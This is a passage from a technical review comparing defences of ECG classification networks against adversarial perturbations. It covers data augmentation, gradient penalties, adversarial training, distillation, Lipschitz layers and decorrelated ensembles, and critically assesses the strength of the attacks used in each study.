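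The perturbation budget may have been extremely small. If the network received voltages in millivolts, the usual unit, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.004 is four microvolts, compared with roughly a thousand for a tall spike. PTB-XL stores voltages in steps of one microvolt, so this budget would be close to the sensor-precision limit that Goodfellow and colleagues suggested. But Zhu and colleagues do not report the scaling or the number and size of the PGD steps, and they did not try an adaptive attack. If the attack could change all 864 inputs freely, it could also raise a beat's recorded maximum without raising any voltage.

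Later work has combined augmentation with adversarial attacks more directly. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025), a study of children with congenital heart disease, selects ECGs near the decision boundary, perturbs them adversarially in ways meant to keep the traces realistic, and trains the model on the originals and the perturbed copies together.

### Imitating misplaced electrodes

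Kim and Lee (2024), in *Graph structure based data augmentation method*, started from a common recording error. Nurses and technicians never place electrodes in exactly the same positions, so each lead views the heart from a slightly wrong angle. Because nearby leads record similar voltages, mixing a little of the other leads into a given lead should roughly imitate the error. For leads $i$ and $j$, let $A_{ij}$ be their average correlation over the dataset. The augmented lead is

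$$\hat X^{(i)} = (1-\lambda)\,X^{(i)} + \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}A_{ij}X^{(j)},$$

with a new random $\lambda$ between 0 and a tuned maximum each time.

The imitation is rough in two respects. First, the weights $A_{ij}$, as printed, don't add up to 1. If the other 11 leads all had the same amplitude as lead $i$ and a correlation of 0.5 with it, the sum would contain 2.75 times the original signal (11 × 0.5²). Unless the code rescales the sum, the augmentation therefore also changes the amplitude. Second, lead II equals lead I plus lead III wherever the electrodes are. Mixing each lead with its own set of weights generally breaks this rule, so some of the augmented ECGs could not have come from any placement of electrodes.

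Kim and Lee trained three kinds of convolutional network on each of three public datasets. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged. Lead mixing alone raised the average F1 across the nine combinations from 0.799 to 0.810. RandAugment alone raised it to 0.813, and the two together raised it to 0.819. In this study, RandAugment chose from four ordinary augmentations (noise, time stretching, smoothing and masking) and tuned their strength.

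Kim and Lee suspected that lead mixing helps because it makes networks robust to misplaced electrodes. Testing this directly would require recordings with known misplacements, which they considered impractical to obtain, so they used adversarial examples as a substitute. As the perturbation budget grew, F1 fell more slowly for a network trained with both RandAugment and lead mixing than for one trained with RandAugment alone. The preprint, *Graph Structure Based Data Augmentation Method* (2022), concludes from this that the accuracy gain "results from robustness". In the published version, Kim and Lee still call the evidence sufficient but concede that there is no straightforward way to prove the explanation by experiment.

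Their own results give a reason to doubt that robustness drives accuracy, since one would then expect the two to rise together. They ran the attack on only one combination, a residual network trained on data from the China Physiological Signal Challenge 2018. Although they observed a clear gain in robustness there, adding lead mixing to RandAugment raised F1 on unaltered ECGs only from 0.8020 to 0.8043.

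PGD, the attack that the preprint cites, is also a poor substitute for a misplaced electrode, which distorts a lead in the same way throughout the recording, whereas PGD chooses a separate change for every sample. Lead mixing makes the network less sensitive along about 12 directions, one per lead, while a ten-second ECG at 500 samples a second has 60,000 inputs. An attack that could change only the mixing weights would have tested the hypothesis better, and it would have been easy to run because the network's gradient with respect to those weights is available. The preprint used a non-adaptive attack and reports the results only as a pair of curves. The experiment suggests that lead mixing gives some protection against adversarial attacks on top of ordinary augmentation, possibly through general regularisation.

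### Augmentation guided by a differential equation

*ODE guided Neural Data Augmentation Techniques for Time Series Data* (Sarkar, Raj and Iyengar, 2019) uses eight datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection for time series classification. Only one, TwoLeadECG, is medical, and its task is to identify which of two leads recorded a heartbeat, not to make a diagnosis.

They first trained a small network to model each series $z(t)$ as the solution of an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so the network outputs the slope $dz/dt$. The simplest augmentation adds this slope to the series, changing each point by at most 0.33 when the series has a range of about 6. Since $z(t+c)\approx z(t)+c\,dz/dt$, this amounts to shifting the series slightly in time wherever the curve is gentle. The augmentation is therefore close to an ordinary time shift, which constrains a network in very few directions.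 A second method changes weak frequencies that together carry less than 10% of the signal's energy.

The most effective method keeps the size of the slope but takes the direction of each change from the gradient of the classifier:

$$z_{\text{aug}} = z + \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{dg}{dz}\Big)\,\Big|\mathrm{clamp}\Big(\frac{dz}{dt}\Big)\Big|,$$

where $g$ is the classifier and "clamp" applies the limit of 0.33. This is FGSM with a step that varies along the series. Training on the results comes close to adversarial training, although Sarkar and colleagues describe generating the examples before training rather than recomputing them as the model changes.

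They attacked the trained networks with FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM). BIM repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result to the perturbation budget, much like PGD without the random start. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the last column is the average over their eight datasets.

| Training data | TwoLeadECG, FGSM | TwoLeadECG, BIM | All eight, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 5.3 | 0.4 | 11 |
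| Change along the slope (better of two variants) | 14.1 | 7.6 | 22 |
| Change in weak frequencies | 14.7 | 7.2 | 19 |
| Size from the slope, random direction | 17.4 | 6.9 | 22 |
| Size from the slope, direction from the classifier | 62.0 | 31.7 | 45 |

The most informative row is the control, which used random directions. It did as well under BIM as moving along the slope, so the direction supplied by the differential equation added nothing on average, although moving along the slope lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points less. Most of the improvement came from the classifier's own gradient. Random changes still doubled accuracy under BIM, from 11% to 22%, which is more than expected from the theory of small noise.

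It also helped to add a training penalty that pulls the network's internal representation of an altered series towards that of the original and away from those of other classes. On TwoLeadECG, the penalty raised one slope-based variant's accuracy under the BIM attack from 6.9% to 29.1%, without using the classifier's gradient to build the training examples.

Sarkar and colleagues do not state the attack budget, and they took the no-augmentation scores from an earlier publication instead of running those attacks. Small differences in implementation could therefore explain part of the gap between the first row and the others. Neither attack was adaptive. Even with the best augmentation, BIM still fooled the network on about two thirds of the TwoLeadECG beats, all of which the network had classified correctly before the attack.

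### Five cheap augmentations and an expensive ensemble

Adversarial training is slow because every training step includes an attack. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, looked for a faster defence. (This is a different Han from the one whose group attacked ECGs with smooth perturbations.) Each of the five candidates puts a layer in front of the classifier that adds uniform noise to random points, sets random points to zero, sets whole segments to zero, adds Gaussian noise everywhere, or smooths the series. The layer appears to stay active at prediction time, since Han averaged accuracy over five runs to allow for the defence's randomness.

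Zeroing segments was the slowest of the five augmentations and increased training time by 14.07%. For the individual augmentations, Han reports only ordinary accuracy, which fell from 82.3% to between 75.2% and 81.3%, so the extra training time can't be matched to a gain in robustness. Han gives attack results only for two combinations. The first picks an augmentation at random on each pass, and its ordinary accuracy was only 62.1%. The second is an ensemble that averages the outputs of six networks, one trained with each augmentation and one trained without any. Training the ensemble took 6.5 times as long as training a single ordinary network, compared with 22 times as long for adversarial training with PGD, but the ensemble has to run all six networks for every prediction.

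Han tested the ensemble on the 128 datasets of the UCR archive with InceptionTime, a convolutional network for time series, and on a subset of them with a second architecture. All six attacks were white-box and could change each value by up to 0.1. The scores for InceptionTime include the following:

| Accuracy (%) | No defence | Adversarial training | Distillation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
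| No attack | 82.3 | 80.7 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| FGSM | 48.6 | 57.9 | 48.0 | 62.9 |
| BIM | 45.3 | 57.7 | 48.3 | 54.3 |
| PGD | 43.7 | 53.8 | 45.7 | 55.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 44.6 | 52.0 | 57.1 | 57.2 |

The ensemble beat adversarial training under five of the six attacks and lost under BIM. But averaging several networks usually raises accuracy with or without an attack. Under PGD, the ensemble led by 2.1 percentage points, less than its 3.2-point lead on unaltered data, and both defences kept about 67% of their ordinary accuracy. With the second architecture, adversarial training kept 80% of its ordinary accuracy under PGD and the ensemble kept 78%. Han did not test an ensemble of six ordinary networks, which would have shown how much the augmentations contribute.

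The scores for distillation suggest that the attacks were too weak. This defence trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, and Han cites Carlini and Wagner as having broken it on images. Here it was more robust than adversarial training against the Carlini-Wagner attack. If an attack fails against a defence it is known to break, its settings are probably at fault, and its failure against a new defence is only weak evidence that the new defence works.

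Han's theoretical argument raises a similar concern. Han argues that random augmentation makes the gradient from one pass a poor guide to the next, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the model's weakest direction. This would hinder an attacker who relies on single gradients, but the damaging perturbations would still exist within the budget, a pattern known as gradient masking. An adaptive attacker could average the gradient over many random draws and all six networks before each step. Han describes no such attack, so the claim that the ensemble beats adversarial training is still unproven.

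### Controlled experiments on images

Researchers have examined augmentation much more carefully for photographs than for time series. Two studies of small colour images vary one factor at a time, which none of the time-series studies does to the same extent.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, added augmentation to adversarial training instead of using it as a replacement. Adversarial training has a characteristic problem called robust overfitting: at some point, accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall, although it continues to rise on attacked training images. Earlier groups had tried to fix this with augmentation and found no benefit. As *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a first version of the same work, puts it, cutout or mixup slowed the decline but did not raise the peak, so one could do as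 well by stopping at the right moment. (Cutout blanks out part of an image.)

Rebuffi and colleagues got a benefit by also averaging the network's weights over the course of training:

$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta .$$

The averaged weights $\theta'$ used for testing mostly reflect the last thousand or so training steps. Averaging works best when successive versions of the network are equally good but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting makes the later versions worse, which also worsens the average. Augmentation that prevents this decline therefore makes averaging more useful, even if no single version improves.

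CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, worked best. It raised robust accuracy by about 3 percentage points over ordinary cropping, while mixup added only 0.9. The best model correctly classified 60.07% of CIFAR-10 test images when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. These scores are more trustworthy than those of the time-series studies because they were measured against a demanding combination of attacks, with many restarts and up to 200 steps. However, the attacks were standard ones and were not designed for this defence.

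Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, tested the effect of augmentation without adversarial training. They compared five newer methods: mixup, a variant of mixup that mixes the network's internal representations, CutMix, cutout, and images from a generative model. They applied each method at ten levels, from 10% to 100% of the training examples, both alone and combined with classical augmentations (cropping, flipping, rotating and changing colours). They then attacked all the networks with 100 steps of PGD.

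Used alone, mixup, its variant and CutMix made networks clearly easier to attack than no augmentation did, and more so as the share of altered examples grew. Cutout was slightly harmful, and generated images helped a little at best. All five improved robustness when combined with the classical methods, but this seems to have come mostly from the classical methods, which gave a large improvement on their own. With mixup, its variant, CutMix or generated images added, the improvement was only slight. The mixup results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which covers small, mostly single-step attacks, but they show that the protection it describes may help little against PGD.

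Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues report two findings that may explain the harm. Networks trained with the harmful augmentations changed their predictions more often when an image was randomly perturbed by a fixed amount, which suggests a more irregular decision boundary. The images these augmentations produced also tended to resemble images that contain only fragile features, meaning patterns that predict the label but make no sense to people. 53% of mixup images did so, compared with 13% of classically augmented ones.

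Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues report their main results at an attack budget of 1/255, which they chose because it was just large enough to separate the methods. At 8/255, all their networks classified less than 1% of the attacked images correctly, whatever the augmentation. Rebuffi's group got 60% right at that budget. The networks differ in size, but the gap is so wide that most of the protection almost certainly came from adversarial training.

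### How much of this applies to ECGs

The classical augmentations did best on images, and most of them have no obvious counterpart for ECGs. Turning a trace upside down resembles the recording error in lead I when someone swaps the arm electrodes. Running it backwards puts the heart's recovery before its contraction. Rotation means nothing for a curve of voltage against time. Changes in brightness resemble changes in amplification, but doctors diagnose hypertrophy partly from unusually tall spikes, so rescaling can make a label wrong. Kim and Lee note that adding a sine wave could make a normal ECG look like atrial flutter, and that nobody can check for such changes across a whole dataset.

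Cropping carries over to ECGs as a small shift in time. Lead mixing may be a better analogue of flips and rotations than anything borrowed from images, since it is based on a variation that occurs in practice and rarely changes the diagnosis. Mixup, cutout and CutMix are the easiest to copy from image work because they require no medical knowledge, but on images all three reduced robustness when used alone. The same may not happen with ECGs, and Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues limit their findings to images, but the result is a reason for caution. No one appears to have repeated their experiment on ECGs, testing each augmentation alone and in combination at several rates under the same attack.

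The finding by Rebuffi and colleagues seems more likely to transfer, because robust overfitting is linked to limited training data rather than to anything specific to photographs. In their experiments, the overfitting disappeared when they added 500,000 images labelled by another model. A hospital with a large archive of unlabelled ECGs could try the same approach.

Three of the borrowed methods have been carefully tested on 12-lead ECGs, though not for adversarial robustness. *Enhancing Cross-Dataset Generalization of 12-Lead ECG Classification Using Advanced Augmentations*, an abstract by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the 2026 Computing in Cardiology conference, describes training a 34-layer network on 6,877 ECGs from the China Physiological Signal Challenge with cutout, CutMix, mixup or a "random" augmentation. All four methods significantly raised F1 on held-out ECGs from the same dataset.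 The random one did best, raising F1 from about 0.736 without augmentation to 0.757.

The ranking changed on 4,175 ECGs from the United States, where only cutout and CutMix gave a significant improvement. The best score, 0.588 with cutout, was about 0.013 higher than without augmentation, while the drop from the Chinese to the American data was around 0.16. The American data share only seven of the nine classes, so the Chinese and American scores are not strictly comparable. Kim and colleagues tested transfer between datasets and ran no attacks, so their results don't show which of these networks would be harder to fool on purpose. They do show that a gain in accuracy on the original dataset is a poor predictor of performance on another dataset, which is a milder test of robustness than an attack.

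### The studies compared

The table also includes the event-merging experiment on hospital records. None of the attacks in it was adaptive.

| Study | Data | Augmentation | Attack | Gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahadori and Lipton | MIMIC-III mortality | Event merging | FGSM | Higher AUROC under attack, shown only as curves | Single-step attack on a deliberately oversized network |
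| Zhu and colleagues | PTB-XL, 12-lead ECGs | Optimal transport from normal towards diseased beats | PGD, steps not stated | Mean AUROC of 0.70 instead of 0.40 at the largest budget | Compared only with class-balancing methods; scaling of the budget unclear |
| Kim and Lee | Three 12-lead ECG datasets, one of them attacked | Mixing of leads | PGD | Slower fall in F1, shown only as curves | Attack does not resemble misplaced electrodes |
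| Sarkar and colleagues | Eight UCR datasets, one of them ECG | Changes based on slope, frequency or classifier gradient | FGSM, BIM | Mean BIM accuracy of 45% instead of 11% with the classifier gradient | Best variant is close to adversarial training; budget not stated |
| Han | UCR archive | Ensemble of five augmentations and one plain network | Six white-box attacks | PGD accuracy of 55.9%, against 53.8% for adversarial training | Attacks probably weak; no ensemble of ordinary networks for comparison |
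| Rebuffi and colleagues | Small images | CutMix and others, with adversarial training and weight averaging | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | About 3 points of robust accuracy | Images only |
| Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues | Small images | Five newer methods at ten rates, with and without classical ones | PGD, 100 steps | Large for classical methods; mostly negative for newer ones alone | Images only; differences vanish at larger budgets |
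| Kim and colleagues | 12-lead ECGs from China and the United States | Cutout, CutMix, mixup, random | None | F1 up by about 0.013 on external data with cutout | Does not measure adversarial robustness |

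## Experiments with regularisation and adversarial training

Most augmentations reduce a network's sensitivity to small input changes only as a side effect. Training can also target that sensitivity directly, either through regularisation, which adds a measure of it to the loss, or through adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples. Several groups have compared these approaches on ECGs using the same attack, so their results are easier to compare than those of the augmentation studies.

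### Penalties on the input gradient

Noise training penalises the input gradient implicitly, as Bishop showed. Jacobian regularisation puts the penalty into the loss. For a recording $x$ with label $y$, the loss becomes

$$L_{CE}(x,y)+\lambda\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_d\Big(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d}\Big)^2},$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, $z_k$ the network's raw score for class $k$ and $x_d$ the $d$-th input value. The square root measures how strongly all the scores respond to all the inputs, and $\lambda$ sets how much that response costs. Because this is an $L_2$ measure, it has the same drawback against an $L_\infty$ attack as noise training.

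Ma and Liang (2020), in *Improve Robustness of DNN for ECG Signal Classification*, proposed a penalty that fits an $L_\infty$ attack better. A network with ReLU units is exactly linear in a small region around each input. There the score of the correct class is $z_y = w_y\cdot x + b_y$, where $w_y$ is the gradient of that score. A perturbation $\delta$ adds $w_y\cdot\delta$ to the score. Ma and Liang treat this addition as noise and the original score as the signal. Within a budget of $\varepsilon$, the noise-to-signal ratio is at most

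$$R = \frac{\varepsilon\,\|w_y\|_1}{|z_y|}.$$

If the correct class has a score of 1 and $\|w_y\|_1$ is 4, an attack with $\varepsilon=0.1$ can lower the score by at most 0.4 as long as the network stays linear. Halving all of a network's scores halves its Jacobian penalty without changing any decision, but it leaves $R$ the same because $R$ includes a division by $z_y$.

The complete loss for a correctly classified recording is

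$$(z_y-1)^2+\sum_{i\neq y}z_i^2+\sum_{i\neq y}\max(0,\,1-z_y+z_i)+\beta\log(1+R),$$

with $\varepsilon$ set to 1 inside $R$. The first two terms pull the correct score towards 1 and the others towards 0, and the third asks for a lead of at least 1. For misclassified recordings, only the first term applies. The penalty covers only the slope of the correct class's score. An attacker can also succeed by raising a wrong class's score, and nothing in $R$ limits how steeply that score rises.

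### Results under 100-step PGD

Ma and Liang first tested the penalty on MIT-BIH, a public collection of 109,446 single heartbeats from 47 people. Each heartbeat has 187 values and one of five labels. Their second paper, *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG* (2020), used CPSC2018, the dataset from the China Physiological Signal Challenge. After removing recordings with multiple diagnoses, they had 5,905 for training, 45 for tuning and 450 for testing. They scaled each lead by its largest value, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is 1% of that lead's tallest peak.

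*A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) contains their fullest comparison. The table shows the test accuracy (%) of its convolutional networks under 100 steps of PGD. Adversarial training used a perturbation budget of 0.1 on MIT-BIH and 0.01 on CPSC2018.

| Training | MIT-BIH, no attack | $\varepsilon=0.05$ | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | CPSC2018, no attack | $\varepsilon=0.005$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
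|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 79.6 | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| Jacobian penalty | 88.5 | 74.5 | 50.1 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 67.3 |
| Noise-to-signal penalty | 93.3 | 86.0 | 72.4 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 67.3 |
| Adversarial training | 91.2 | 82.7 | 64.7 | 82.7 | 75.6 | 63.6 |

All three defences greatly improved robustness. The noise-to-signal penalty did best on MIT-BIH, but on CPSC2018 it tied with the Jacobian penalty. Under the strongest attack shown, each classified 303 of 450 recordings correctly, compared with 286 for adversarial training. In the second 2020 paper, a stronger Jacobian penalty reached 68% accuracy at the same attack strength and 80% on clean recordings.

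The lead on MIT-BIH may be partly due to chance. Ma and Liang tried several values of $\beta$ and kept the one that did best on validation data. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the network's validation accuracy was 58% for $\beta=0.2$, 74% for 0.3 and 53% for 0.4. A gradual change in the strength of a penalty should not produce such jumps, so the results probably depend heavily on chance in the training runs. Averaged over values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.8, the accuracy was 64%, about the same as the 65% for adversarial training. On CPSC2018, where tuning used 45 recordings, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 93% and then fell to 67% as $\beta$ increased from 0.9 to 1.1.

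PGD may also have overstated the robustness of the penalised networks. In the first 2020 paper, Ma and Liang trained a small fully connected network with the noise-to-signal penalty and attacked it with PGD at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Its accuracy was 69% after 20 steps and 61% after 100, so the extra steps were still strengthening the attack. They then used SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by querying the network at random points near the input. SPSA lowered accuracy to about 51% on a subset of 810 beats, so PGD evidently missed many damaging perturbations within the budget despite its full access to the network.

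### Adversarial training

A gradient penalty looks only at the slope at the original recording. Adversarial training searches the whole region that the attacker may reach. In the version that most ECG studies use, the attacked and the original recordings share the loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[c\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+(1-c)\,L(\theta,x,y)\Big].$$

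With $c=0.5$, this amounts to adding one altered copy of each recording, with the original label, so adversarial training is a form of data augmentation. PGD has to recompute the copies throughout training because an old perturbation may no longer cause errors in the updated network.

For very small perturbation budgets, regularisation and adversarial training are nearly equivalent, because adversarial training acts as an $L_1$ penalty on the gradient of the loss. For larger budgets, the curvature of the loss also matters, because the loss can have a gentle slope at the recording and a steep one a short distance away. This may be why the Jacobian-trained network on MIT-BIH fell from 50% at $\varepsilon=0.1$ to 2% at 0.2.

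Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. On CPSC2018, Ma and Liang needed about 2 hours for ordinary training and 12 for adversarial training with 20 steps. They estimated that training with 100 steps would take 60 hours, and that trying 11 budgets with 100 steps would take 27.5 days. Gradient penalties are also slow, because training has to differentiate the gradient itself. The noise-to-signal penalty took 12 hours on CPSC2018, and the Jacobian penalty, which needs the gradients of all nine class scores, took 24.

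The objective also doesn't train the network to withstand perturbations outside the training budget. On CPSC2018, the network trained with a budget of 0.01 classified 64% of recordings correctly at that budget, 22% at 0.03 and 7% at 0.05. A network trained at 0.05 classified 40% correctly at 0.05, but its clean accuracy was 73% instead of 83%. Larger budgets also make it less likely that the original label is still correct for the perturbed recording. If a perturbation makes one rhythm look like another, the network learns the wrong diagnosis.

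A network can also remain vulnerable to perturbations within the budget it was trained on. Ma and Liang ran the smooth attack that Han and colleagues designed for ECGs. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the CPSC2018 network trained at 0.05 had an accuracy of 57% under PGD but only 34% under the smooth attack. Smoothed perturbations stay within the same $L_\infty$ budget, so PGD could in principle have found them. Uniform random noise of up to 0.05 also reduced this network's accuracy, to 59%, while the ordinary network kept 75%.

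Ma and Liang conclude that adversarial training protects only against the type of attack used in training. Another explanation is that the training attack was too crude. Their default PGD step was 0.01, as large as the whole budget of the network trained at 0.01, so each value could only jump between the original and the edges of the budget. A network can learn to defeat such a coarse search without becoming robust, which is a form of gradient masking. The results are therefore more useful as a warning about how to carry out adversarial training on ECGs than as a measure of how well it can work.

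### Distillation with adversarial examples

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same design in turn. The first learns from the usual labels. The second learns from the probabilities that the first one assigns, such as 80% normal and 20% atrial fibrillation, which tell it which recordings are ambiguous. A temperature $T$ controls how soft these probabilities are:

$$F_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

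For two classes with scores of 4 and 1, the probabilities are 95% and 5% at $T=1$ but 57% and 43% at $T=10$. A high temperature also shrinks the gradients of the probabilities, which hinders gradient-based attacks but does not necessarily remove the errors.

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022) added examples from the smooth attack to the training of both networks. They used the single-lead recordings and the type of network that Han and colleagues had attacked, and trained five networks with each defence. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. In the column for reused perturbations, the attacker computed the perturbations on an undefended network. In the other columns, the attacker targeted the defended network.

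| Defence | PGD, reused | PGD, direct | Smooth attack, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Jacobian penalty | 75.2 | 38.1 | 42.2 |
| Defensive distillation | 75.6 | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| Noise-to-signal penalty | 83.2 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| Adversarial training | 85.4 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| Adversarial distillation | 86.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |

The Jacobian penalty appears to work well until the attacker targets the defended network directly, when it is no better than no defence. Adversarial distillation beat plain adversarial training by about two and a half points under both direct attacks. The spread across the five runs was well under one point for each, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the gap. However, adversarial distillation trains two networks for 100 epochs each, while plain adversarial training had 100 epochs in total. The advantage did not come from a high temperature,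 since the published scores use $T=1$.

Shao and colleagues put the penalties at a disadvantage. They took $\lambda=44$ from Ma and Liang's work on CPSC2018, where the voltages ran from −1 to 1. Shao and colleagues' own attack used steps of 1 and a budget of 10, which suggests that their network received voltages in the recorder's raw units, with peaks in the hundreds or more. The gradient per raw unit would then be hundreds of times smaller, and the same $\lambda$ would hardly penalise it. The noise-to-signal penalty has the same problem. The table therefore doesn't contradict Ma and Liang's results or show whether penalties or adversarial training work better on these recordings.

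The adversarially trained networks had another advantage, because they were trained on examples from the smooth attack and tested on the same attack with more steps. The smooth attack starts from PGD, so PGD was not a new kind of attack for them either. Shao and colleagues also describe duplicating recordings from the rarer classes before splitting the data. Copies of the same recording could then end up in both the training and test sets, which would inflate all the scores.

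They also tried a black-box attack that starts from a recording of another class and moves it gradually towards the original. Each defended network classified between 88% and 92% of the resulting recordings correctly. But the attack had targeted undefended networks, so this test shows only that the perturbations rarely transferred to defended ones.

### Lipschitz constraints and channel suppression

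Changing the architecture offers another way to limit sensitivity. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, combined two such changes with adversarial training. (This Chen is not the one behind *ECGadv*.) The first replaces the final layers with neurons that compute a distance,

$$u(v)=\|v-w\|_\infty+b,$$

where $v$ is the neuron's input and $w$ a learned reference point. If no entry of $v$ changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the distance can't change by more than $\varepsilon$ either. Stacking such layers preserves this limit, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the leading class is ahead by more than $2\varepsilon$, no change of that size to $v$ can alter the decision.

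This guarantee does not extend to changes in the ECG itself, because the distance layers receive features from ordinary convolutional layers, which can turn a tiny change in voltage into a large change in $v$. The second change was meant to reduce this amplification. Chen and colleagues observed that adversarial examples activate channels (the outputs of individual filters) that natural recordings of the same class rarely activate. They therefore trained an auxiliary classifier to learn a weight for each channel's relevance to each class, and used these weights to suppress the less relevant channels. At test time, the weights depend on the class that the auxiliary classifier predicts, so an attacker who fools this classifier can make the network suppress the wrong channels.

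On MIT-BIH, the finished network classified 92.4% of beats correctly without an attack and 85.3% under 100-step PGD at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Ma and Liang's noise-to-signal network scored 72.4% on the same test beats with the same number of steps and budget. Momentum-based and Carlini–Wagner attacks did no better than PGD against the finished network, which makes the result more credible.

On CPSC2018, accuracy stayed at 84.9% under PGD with a budget of 0.01. But a version of the iterative attack that adds momentum, so that each step also follows the direction of earlier ones, lowered accuracy to 61.3% at the same budget. Even with ten times the budget, PGD left accuracy at 74.7%. A single FGSM step raised it to 86.7%, so an attacker would have done better to leave the recording alone. PGD was clearly failing on this network. The reported lead over Ma and Liang's penalties on CPSC2018 is based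 on PGD scores, so it may not exist. The 61.3% accuracy under the momentum attack is below the 67.3% that both penalties achieved under PGD, though nobody has run the momentum attack on the networks trained with those penalties.

Chen and colleagues also measured each component's contribution, using a score introduced by Ma and Liang, which is the square root of the product of clean accuracy and average accuracy over a range of budgets. On MIT-BIH, the new architecture scored 53.0 with ordinary training, below the 56.8 of a standard residual network, and 91.0 with standard adversarial training. The architecture therefore helps there only in combination with adversarial training. A residual network trained against the same attacks scored 68.8 by this measure but 83.4 by the equivalent measure based on F1. The two measures usually agree closely, so one of these scores may be a misprint, and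 the architecture's contribution could be about 8 points rather than 22.

The choice of settings probably inflated the results. Chen and colleagues tried five weights for the auxiliary classifier's loss, and the scores on MIT-BIH ranged from 60.7 to 91.0. The scores for the best weight are identical to the final test scores, which suggests that they chose the weight using the test set.

A further weakness of all the MIT-BIH results is that the training and test sets probably contain heartbeats from the same people. Each class has almost exactly 80% of its beats in the training set, as a random split of beats would produce. The researchers also balanced the classes in the test set by repeating the rarer beats, so 162 distinct beats of the rarest class determine a fifth of the accuracy.

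### Ensembles that learn different features

An attack that fools one network often fools another trained on the same data, because both have learned similar features. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, trained ensembles whose members must rely on different features. Their decorrelation penalty is essentially

$$-\log(1-r^2),$$

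where $r^2$ is the share of the variation in one network's features that a linear function of another network's features can predict. An $r^2$ of 0.9 costs 2.3, and an $r^2$ of 0.5 costs 0.7. They also tried Fourier partitioning, which gives each network a different band of frequencies from the ECG. Decorrelation added about 10 minutes to nearly six hours of training per network, and partitioning added almost nothing.

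Wiedeman and Wang wanted an ensemble that recognises when it might be wrong, so that a clinician can take over. They measured uncertainty as

$$H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k f_k(x)\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H\big(f_k(x)\big),$$

where $f_k(x)$ holds the class probabilities from network $k$ and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The result is large only if the networks disagree. If two networks are each certain of a different class, it is 0.69. If both give each of two classes 50%, it is zero.

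The table shows results in per cent for the single-lead recordings that Shao and colleagues also used. "Uncertainty accuracy" is the share of cases in which the ensemble is either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all thresholds for certainty.

| Ensemble | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD $\varepsilon=10$ | Accuracy, PGD $\varepsilon=50$ | Uncertainty accuracy, PGD $\varepsilon=50$ |
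|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8 | 66.8 | 2.8 | 17.5 |
| Decorrelated | 84.4 | 68.2 | 15.1 | 44.2 |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6 | 59.0 | 5.6 | 67.7 |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4 | 78.6 | 53.3 | 57.2 |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1 | 76.8 | 58.6 | 56.3 |

Decorrelation with partitioning did not make the ensemble's predictions robust. At the larger budget, the ensemble was wrong about 94% of the time, but its networks disagreed often enough to flag many of the errors. Flagging is useful only if people can read the flagged recordings. On unaltered recordings, the ensemble also flagged only about 20% of its errors on average across thresholds. The attack targeted all the networks at once, which is a demanding test of accuracy, but an attacker who wanted to avoid review would also try to make the networks agree on the wrong diagnosis.

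Adversarial training was the only method that kept accuracy above 50% at $\varepsilon=50$. At $\varepsilon=10$, the adversarially trained ensemble scored 78.6%, the same as the single networks of Shao and colleagues. The two groups used different test sets, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the similar results are some evidence that adversarial training gives similar protection in different studies.

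To imitate clinical use, Wiedeman and Wang mixed equal numbers of unaltered and attacked recordings. They had each ensemble classify the cases it was most certain about and assumed that clinicians would classify the rest correctly. On 12-lead recordings from CPSC2018, the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble left the fewest errors. The ordinary ensemble did slightly better when all the recordings were unaltered.

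### The price in accuracy and calibration

On MIT-BIH, Ma and Liang's defences lowered clean accuracy by between 0.5 and 5.3 percentage points. On CPSC2018, all three defences raised it by about three points, probably because the network had few recordings to learn from and needed regularisation. Shao and colleagues' networks had clean accuracies of roughly 86% to 87% with or without a defence. Clean accuracy fell sharply with larger perturbation budgets. It dropped from 80% to 63% for a CPSC2018 network that Ma and Liang trained at 0.1. In Wiedeman and Wang's experiments on the same collection, adversarial training lowered it from 80.3% to 58.4%.

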